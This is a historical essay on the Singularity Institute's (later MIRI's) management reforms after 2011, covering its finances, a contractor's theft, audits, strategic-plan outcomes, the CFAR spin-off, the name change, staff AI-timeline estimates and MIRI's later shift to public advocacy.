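SI's tax returns partly support Yudkowsky. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists SI's 2010 revenue as $914,898, about 45% more than its gross receipts in 2009. Revenue rose only about 3% in 2011, although spending rose by nearly half. So the money came before most of the reforms, and it paid for the people who carried them out. But it can't explain why SI had no staff worklogs or working donor database in its first eleven years.

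Muehlhauser blamed the problems on SI's having ignored standard advice. He took over with no management experience and wrote that he had handled almost every problem by reading what experts recommended, consulting people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. When he called SI's advisers, most were pleased to hear from him and said nobody from SI had ever asked their advice. The donor database, the expense tracking and the basic management were all "literally from the Nonprofits for Dummies book". He concluded that the barrier to many of these things had been "a gap in general rationality", not a lack of money. He also admitted that when he arrived in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate.

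An insider objected that colleagues had tried harder than this. While running the fellows programme, Salamon had read beginners' books on managing people and being productive, because she knew she lacked those skills. Staff had also started a strategic plan several times, put somewhere between 400 and 1,800 hours into these attempts in total, and abandoned each one because it was taking too long. The insider said people were exhausted by other problems and hoped that someone better suited would handle the administration.

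This makes the failure more understandable, but it doesn't support the argument about money. SI had already spent several times as many hours on plans it never finished as Muehlhauser spent on one it completed. The insider also believed that the fellows programme was partly meant to find replacements for the existing managers. Another insider disputed this. The programme's internal scoring system rewarded conference papers and popularity on LessWrong, but gave no points for improving the organisation or for administrative work beyond cleaning the house and giving people lifts. This second insider had offered to help SI directly and been told to start another business instead.

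Yudkowsky then explained that he had not meant to blame a lack of funds. "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this," he wrote. He had relied on others to run it while he worked on Friendly AI and wrote his essays, but they hadn't succeeded either. Money mattered because it kept SI going until it could take a chance on paying Muehlhauser to stay, well before anyone knew he would become director.

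This is the most convincing of the explanations from inside SI. It explains why the cheap reforms came late as well as the expensive ones, since even a free worklog needs a manager who will insist on it. But one reader doubted that SI had been actively looking for people like Muehlhauser and Helm, and thought it had "stumbled across" them. If so, donors had funded SI for several years while it waited for such people to turn up.

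David Gerard, a commenter who had watched two Wikimedia charities and a music association in Western Australia develop, thought SI was fairly normal. He said charities often begin as a "tax-deductible band of conspirators" and take years to become professional organisations. In his view, the necessary changes look obvious afterwards, and everyone feels stupid. He based this on a handful of cases and some anecdotes, but his account fits SI's history well. Another commenter added that most charities run this badly probably close early, because they have no donor like Peter Thiel to keep them going.

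Gerard later wrote a blog post urging people to read *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. Yudkowsky replied that he had read it in 2000, when he was founding SI, so Muehlhauser had been wrong to think that nobody had read it. But a founder with hardly any donors or staff has little use for a donor database, and could easily have forgotten the advice by the time SI needed it. SI had lacked a manager who would go back to such advice and act on it.

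Readers noticed that the admissions supported Karnofsky's argument about rationality. Muehlhauser took the point seriously, and wondered whether people at SI were rational in general or only good at philosophy, and whether they were any more rational than someone who could keep a small business running for five years. One reader asked whether SI's disagreements with mainstream AI researchers might also come from neglecting basics. Bad bookkeeping is very weak evidence about whether a particular argument about AI is sound, but it is a better reason to doubt SI's judgement where outsiders had to take it on trust. Muehlhauser later added that, after a conversation with Yudkowsky, several apparent blunders seemed to him less foreseeable, or not mistakes at all.

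### The theft and the audit

SI reported the loss on its 2009 tax return as "Misappropriation of assets, by a contractor". A LessWrong reader quoted the entry in *SIAI Fundraising*, a draft analysis of SI's finances, and commenters added details. Vassar had told supporters in a December 2009 email that the legal case limited what he could say, but that the contractor had taken advantage of SI's trust. An early report of an arrest put the loss at $51,000, less than half the eventual figure. Muehlhauser's list dated the theft to 2010, but the tax return and Vassar's email both point to 2009.

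The contractor needed access to SI's money to do the job, and the controls on that access were too weak. SI also paid about $33,000 a year to share an accountant with two other charities. According to the insider who defended Salamon, colleagues had informally expected the accountant to notice this sort of thing. There were other signs of loose bookkeeping. *SIAI*, the finished version of the financial analysis, found that the 2006 return began the year with $70,179 less than the previous return implied. The analyst thought SI had left some expenses out of part of the earlier form and that no money was missing.

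By November 2011 SI had recovered some of the stolen money and was waiting for a January court date over most of it. In May 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that SI had won "stipulated judgments", court orders whose terms both sides accept, for much of the sum and was going back to court for the rest. Such an order establishes that the money is owed but does not guarantee payment. Neither statement included a figure for the amount recovered.

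A commenter suggested that many charities hide thefts because donors punish them for the loss and give no credit for the honesty. A participant in the board's decision replied that the board had expected and discussed this but reported the theft anyway, partly to avoid having a secret that others could expose and partly because it owed donors honesty. Embezzlers also tend to move from charity to charity until one is willing to accept the embarrassment and prosecute.

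SI had less choice about disclosing the theft than this account implies. Venable's *A Primer on Detecting, Preventing, and Investigating Fraud* explains that since 2008 larger American charities have had to disclose any theft above 5% of their gross receipts. SI was large enough for the rule to apply, and it had lost about 19%. The board could still choose whether to pursue the contractor and whether to write to supporters, and it deserves credit for doing both. Other nonprofits had suffered thefts too, and KQED's *Local Nonprofits on List of Organizations Hit by Theft, Fraud* has nearly 50 names, including the San Francisco Ballet. Karnofsky complained that SI had never published a satisfactory account of what happened and how the case was going.

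After his critique appeared, a reader reported that a friend studying accounting would never give to a charity without audited accounts. SI had none, although it had promised them in its strategic plan. Muehlhauser replied that SI first had to hire a bookkeeper to put its books in order, that all this required donations, and that many charities of its size skipped audits because of the expense. Finding a firm to do the work for free was "somewhere around #27" on his urgent to-do list. He offered to let donors earmark gifts for an audit and promised to make sure SI honoured their wishes.

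MIRI took years to get the audit. Its *Transparency and Financials* lists an independent accountant's review for each year from 2012 to 2015 and an auditor's report for every year from 2016. In a review, an accountant questions the managers and looks for figures that seem wrong, but does not test the underlying records as an auditor would. California requires an audit once a charity takes in $2 million a year, and ProPublica's figures show that MIRI first passed that mark in 2016, so it looks as though MIRI began audits then because of the law rather than the 2011 plan.

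An audit might not have caught the theft. Venable cites an estimate that external audits uncover less than 4% of frauds. By May 2012, SI had three or four people checking its bank accounts. This probably protected donors more than an audit would have, and it cost almost nothing.

### The July reply

Muehlhauser published a fuller answer in July 2012, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, to explain to a broad audience why he thought reducing existential risk was so important and why SI was a good place to donate. He praised Karnofsky as intelligent and capable of changing his mind about big questions.

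Karnofsky responded that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky were using the wrong test, since they seemed to think it was enough to show that the risk from AI was overwhelmingly important and that SI compared well with other groups working on it. He did not accept that reducing existential risk should dominate a donor's choices. He also thought Muehlhauser had argued only that solving the problem would be very valuable, and had not shown how likely a donor was to help solve it. SI's management mattered so much to him for this reason. In May he had written that he would be extremely wary of a group with poor general competence even if he fully accepted its mission and saw nobody else pursuing it. Better bookkeeping could remove one reason for doubt without settling the disagreement about what donors should compare SI with.

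Muehlhauser had shown some concern that frank discussion might reduce donations. He asked the reader who had raised the missing audit to make clear that the comment was not necessarily advice to stop giving, and the reader added a note saying so. The response to the earlier analysis of SI's finances suggests that openness could either encourage or discourage donors. After going through the tax returns, its author became much more likely to donate, and so did some readers. But the draft wrongly described a line of programme expenses as an $83,934 bonus to Yudkowsky, and one past donor called this the worst thing they had ever learned about SI. Yudkowsky explained that he had received only his normal salary. A reader who had always assumed that SI paid its staff too much then gave $10, partly as an apology.

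## What became of the plans

In *Revisiting SI’s 2011 strategic plan*, from late July 2012, Muehlhauser reviewed each goal and concluded that SI was "a bit behind" where he had hoped to be. The plan had no deadlines, but he remembered hoping to do most of it by the end of that year. He had repeated and added to its goals in the two Q&As. In December 2011 Louie had also told donors, in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, to expect a new website in the first quarter of 2012 and a document on open research problems during the year.

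### Papers and open problems

In January 2012 Muehlhauser said that three chapters were coming out in the book *The Singularity Hypothesis* and one in *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, along with an article on how hard AI is to build. The article appeared that year, but academic publishing delays pushed the chapters beyond the end of 2012.

In his January 2013 letter to supporters, which MIRI still hosts, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all past years combined, not counting those held up by the delays. That was generous, since SI's research fellows had published four peer-reviewed papers by the end of 2011 and published four in 2012. Kaj Sotala, whom SI hired only late in 2012, wrote or co-wrote three of that year's four. SI's outside research associates published four more. Still, the fellows had matched eleven years'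 output in one, which was a real improvement. Readers could also download drafts of the delayed chapters from SI's website.

The outline of open problems took longer. Muehlhauser had started it by January 2012, and in July he said that his essay *So You Want to Save the World* had done part of the job and that Yudkowsky would do the rest in a series of posts beginning in late August. In late September a reader asked whether the series was still coming. By December Yudkowsky had written twelve posts on epistemology as preparation for it, and MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) still listed the series as a plan for the coming months. The nearest thing to a full outline was probably the technical agenda that MIRI compiled for a conference in January 2015, three years after the promise.

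Wei Dai had wanted to see SI's estimates of the risks, and estimating them was one of the plan's goals. "Alas, we haven't done much of this," Muehlhauser wrote in July. Salamon was working on a simple model, but Muehlhauser lacked the money to hire a researcher for the rest.

### The website and the annual report

SI's new website was a few months late but was running by July 2012. SI used it for less than a year before moving to a new address and design in February 2013. The redesigned site had SI's research on the front page and, according to MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013), a page on transparency.

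The annual report seems not to have appeared in 2012. SI did not list one among the year's accomplishments in December, or in its plans for the months ahead. Donors got monthly progress reports instead, and later a newsletter. In the first progress report, MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), Muehlhauser admitted that SI hadn't "done a good job of communicating our progress".

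His July review was probably more useful to donors than a conventional annual report. He told them that someone had pledged $46,000 and never paid it, despite repeated reminders. He said SI wasn't yet applying for grants, another of the December promises, because it needed to be "fixed up" first. He also reported that Yudkowsky's rationality books were on hold until a professional science writer could work on them, although one had been with agents and publishers in January. One reader said the delay to the books was the only part of the review that really disappointed them.

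### Rationality training and Yudkowsky's return

JoshuaZ had asked in the first Q&A why a charity concerned with AI was teaching people to think. Muehlhauser answered, in the transcript posted by lukeprog, that experiments eventually correct a researcher's biases in most sciences, but nobody can try an intelligence explosion and see how it turns out. People would have to make the right predictions in advance, so they needed to reason unusually well. He said better reasoning would also help more people understand the problem.

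He also made a more practical argument, that Yudkowsky's essays had created the LessWrong community, some of whose members worked on AI problems. The Harry Potter story Yudkowsky was writing about rationality had also, to Muehlhauser's surprise, brought in perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money SI raised in its summer 2011 matching drive. This is good evidence that the writing attracted supporters, but not that the training made anyone better at predicting what AI would do, which was the more important claim.

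Muehlhauser accepted that many people didn't see the connection, and said SI would move the training to a separate body so that donors could support either one. SI kept this promise more fully than any other. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) had charitable status by July 2012, ran five workshops that year and relied entirely on its own funding by January 2013. Muehlhauser called it perhaps the most impressive thing SI had done that year, but also said the effort that went into it was the main reason SI was behind on everything else. Salamon became CFAR's director, so SI lost one of the four research fellows it had in September 2011.

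Yudkowsky planned to go back to AI full-time once the spin-off existed. He had at least partly done so by November 2012, when he spent a week in Berkeley working with Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász on a mathematical problem related to Friendly AI. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), SI mainly wanted to find out how large such a team should be and whether the problem was tractable. The four estimated that they had made enough progress for one to three papers.

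### Selling the Summit and changing the name

In January 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that SI was "expanding the Singularity Summit brand". Eleven months later SI sold the Summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that taught courses on new technology. Singularity University had first approached SI in late 2011, so SI already had a possible buyer when Muehlhauser wrote about expansion. He may have expected the talks to fail, or thought that a larger owner would expand the Summit. The 2012 Summit went ahead in San Francisco, with speakers including Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker. SI put most of the proceeds of the sale into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team.

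The sale also led SI to change its name. On 30 January 2013, MIRI (2013) announced that it had agreed to the change so that people would not confuse the Singularity Institute with Singularity University. It chose a very general name after researchers told it in market research that they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". One LessWrong reader suspected that the institute wanted to escape an embarrassing reputation, and another pointed to the agreement with the buyer.

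The management reforms had little to do directly with the name change. SI needed a new name because of the sale, and it picked one that suited its move towards technical research. But Muehlhauser was partly responsible for that move. He wrote in July 2012 that he had been fighting for it since he became director, and he regarded the CFAR spin-off as a large part of it. With the training and the Summit gone, most of SI's remaining work was research.

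In 2013 he explained why he preferred technical research to more work on strategy. He said hard mathematics attracted academics as well as very able young people, some of whom would later become good strategists, as Christiano had. John Baez and Tim Gowers, he said, were discussing MIRI's first mathematical result online within hours of its publication. He had held up Gowers's Polymath Project as a model in the video. He also thought MIRI would learn how hard Friendly AI was only by working on it, though he doubted that MIRI itself would build most of a Friendly AI.

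### What Friendly AI would cost

When MileyCyrus asked for a budget, Muehlhauser estimated, in the answers MIRI keeps online, that ten top researchers on academic salaries would cost tens of millions of dollars over a decade. He put the groundwork before that, such as outreach, early papers and the Summit, at between $500,000 and $3 million a year. When XiXiDu asked what SI would do with $100 million, he said he would probably try to recruit each of the world's leading mathematicians, physicists, AI researchers and formal philosophers in person.

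SI was a long way from this. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013) reports that the fundraiser raised $230,000, half of it from donors who had agreed to match other people's gifts. SI had extended the deadline by two weeks. MIRI's budget then grew to $950,000 in 2014 and about $1.75 million in 2016, when it employed seven technical researchers. At that rate, ten researchers would have cost about $25 million over a decade, so Muehlhauser's cost estimate was about right.

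MIRI eventually spent that much. Its expenses ran between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, according to MIRI (2025), for a total of more than $30 million, though towards the end much of this went on public communication. MIRI did not solve the problem, but Muehlhauser had said only that a serious attempt would need at least that much money, not that it would be enough.

### When would it arrive?

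Wix had asked how much staff disagreed about the date of the singularity. Muehlhauser instead asked them when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, assuming no global catastrophe stopped progress. He took the question from a 2011 survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford. Five people at SI replied, whom he did not name.

| Respondent | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
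|---|---|---|---|
| SI staff member | 2025 | 2045 | 2100 |
| SI staff member | 2027 | 2055 | 2160 |
| SI staff member | 2030 | 2060 | 2200 |
| SI staff member | 2025 | 2073 | 2168 |
| SI staff member | 2040 | 2080 | 2200 |
| Oxford survey, median without five outliers | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |

The staff's median date for an even chance of AI was 2060, ten years later than the survey's. Later in 2012 Sotala and Stuart Armstrong of the Oxford institute studied 95 published forecasts of AI and found that many of them put it 15 to 25 years away, whether the forecaster was writing in the 1950s or the 2000s. All five people at SI had given central dates further off than that, between 33 and 68 years away, and their ranges were wide, as Armstrong and Sotala recommended.

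Those central dates now look late by MIRI's own estimates. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says its researchers would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, and would not rule out its arrival within a year or two. Even the earliest of the five central estimates is at the far end of that range. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Soares, MIRI's president, thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left.

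XiXiDu had asked what SI would do if AGI were at most ten years away. Muehlhauser said it depended on who knew. If the evidence was public, SI would find it easier to raise money and recruit people for Friendly AI, but hundreds of well-funded AGI programmes might also start, and SI would be unlikely to outpace them. SI could then develop and widely share safety methods that would also work, though less well, on AGIs not designed to be Friendly. If only SI and its supporters found the evidence convincing, SI might keep quiet to avoid starting a race and ask individual donors for much more money.

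MIRI has since done something like both. According to the history on MIRI's website, its leaders grew more worried about near-term AI in 2017. They started a new line of research, kept it largely private and spent far more. After ChatGPT drew public attention to the subject, they turned to persuading governments to stop the race to build AGI. Muehlhauser did not mention that option in 2012. He assumed that others would keep building AGI and that SI's job was to make the result safer.

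### His conditions for changing course

JoshuaZ asked what would make SI rethink its purpose. Muehlhauser answered in the video that SI would shift its efforts considerably if AI turned out to be far off and a biological attack likely within a decade or two. If other organisations were doing SI's work, including Friendly AI, more efficiently and on a larger scale, it would make sense to close SI and give them its donors and staff. If the effective giving movement proved much better at attracting people to the cause, SI might hand over its outreach and keep only a core research team.

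SI did roughly the last of these in 2013, when Muehlhauser argued that CFAR, the Oxford institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism were doing strategy and movement-building well enough for MIRI to concentrate on mathematics.

MIRI has not closed, although AI companies now have safety teams of their own. It believes that nobody is on track to solve the problem in time, so by Muehlhauser's test it has no better organisation to hand its work to. The test's weakness is that SI would judge whether anyone else was doing the job properly. Muehlhauser also left out the possibility that SI's own research would prove too slow, which later changed MIRI most. Its leaders concluded this in 2020, and by about 2022 technical research was no longer its main work, although Quartz had hoped for a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI by 2026.

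### Later verdicts on the turnaround

Muehlhauser stayed until 2015. Timelines credits him with greatly improving MIRI's professionalism and its reputation with donors. Soares, who succeeded him that June, also began with a public Q&A, a three-hour session on the Effective Altruism Forum. Soares wrote that MIRI had "improved greatly under Luke's guidance", and that Muehlhauser and his managers had spent the past year or so tightening up its daily operations. New directors usually praise their predecessors, but the remark about operations is specific and suggests that the clean-up Muehlhauser described in 2012 took most of his time in charge.

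Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he had changed his mind about the risks of advanced AI and now considered them a major priority. That year Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he ran, gave MIRI $500,000 but said the grant was not a full endorsement. After asking academics to review MIRI's papers, it had compared the work to what a graduate student might do in one to three years without supervision. It also gave $5.5 million to a new centre for AI safety at Berkeley.

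A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the comparison with a student was a little harsh but found the review damning overall. MIRI's reply seemed to be that even specialists couldn't appreciate its work without long discussions with MIRI, and the critic doubted that the gap in understanding could be so wide. The critic bet Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favorable, and lost. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Some of the staff involved in the 2016 review had previously worked with MIRI, so these grants are not entirely independent evidence of MIRI's quality.

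The test that quartz proposed in 2011 provides better evidence. In 2016 MIRI's researchers and associates had two papers at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a leading conference in the field. MIRI also released *Logical Induction*, which gives a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* was the kind of precise, self-contained result that quartz had asked for, on a problem that Yudkowsky's decision-theory draft had only begun to address.

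### Secrecy, then a public campaign

Commenting on Muehlhauser's video, XiXiDu had predicted that SI would keep most of its progress secret. In 2013 Muehlhauser still said MIRI was concentrating on research it could safely publish. In 2018 MIRI decided to withhold its new research unless it had a particular reason to release it.

XiXiDu had been right about the policy, but seven years early. The policy also made bryjnar's objection to secret research relevant again. MIRI's spending and team size both peaked in 2020, and donors had to take much of the work they funded on trust. When MIRI's leaders reported on the results, they said that progress had been slow and that they no longer expected the work to succeed in time.

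Secrecy matters much less to MIRI's work now because most of that work is public argument. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty to hold back the development of AI far more capable than people. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and reported six new papers from its governance team. MIRI still does a little technical research.

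MIRI is also more open about money than SI was in 2011. In its 2025 fundraiser, the first in six years, it told donors how it expected to divide a budget of about $8 million between operations, outreach and research. It raised just over $1.8 million of its $6 million target, even with a matching grant of $1.6 million.

Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the institute in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In the autumn of 2026, MIRI was giving away 1,000 copies of a book that argues for stopping that progress.
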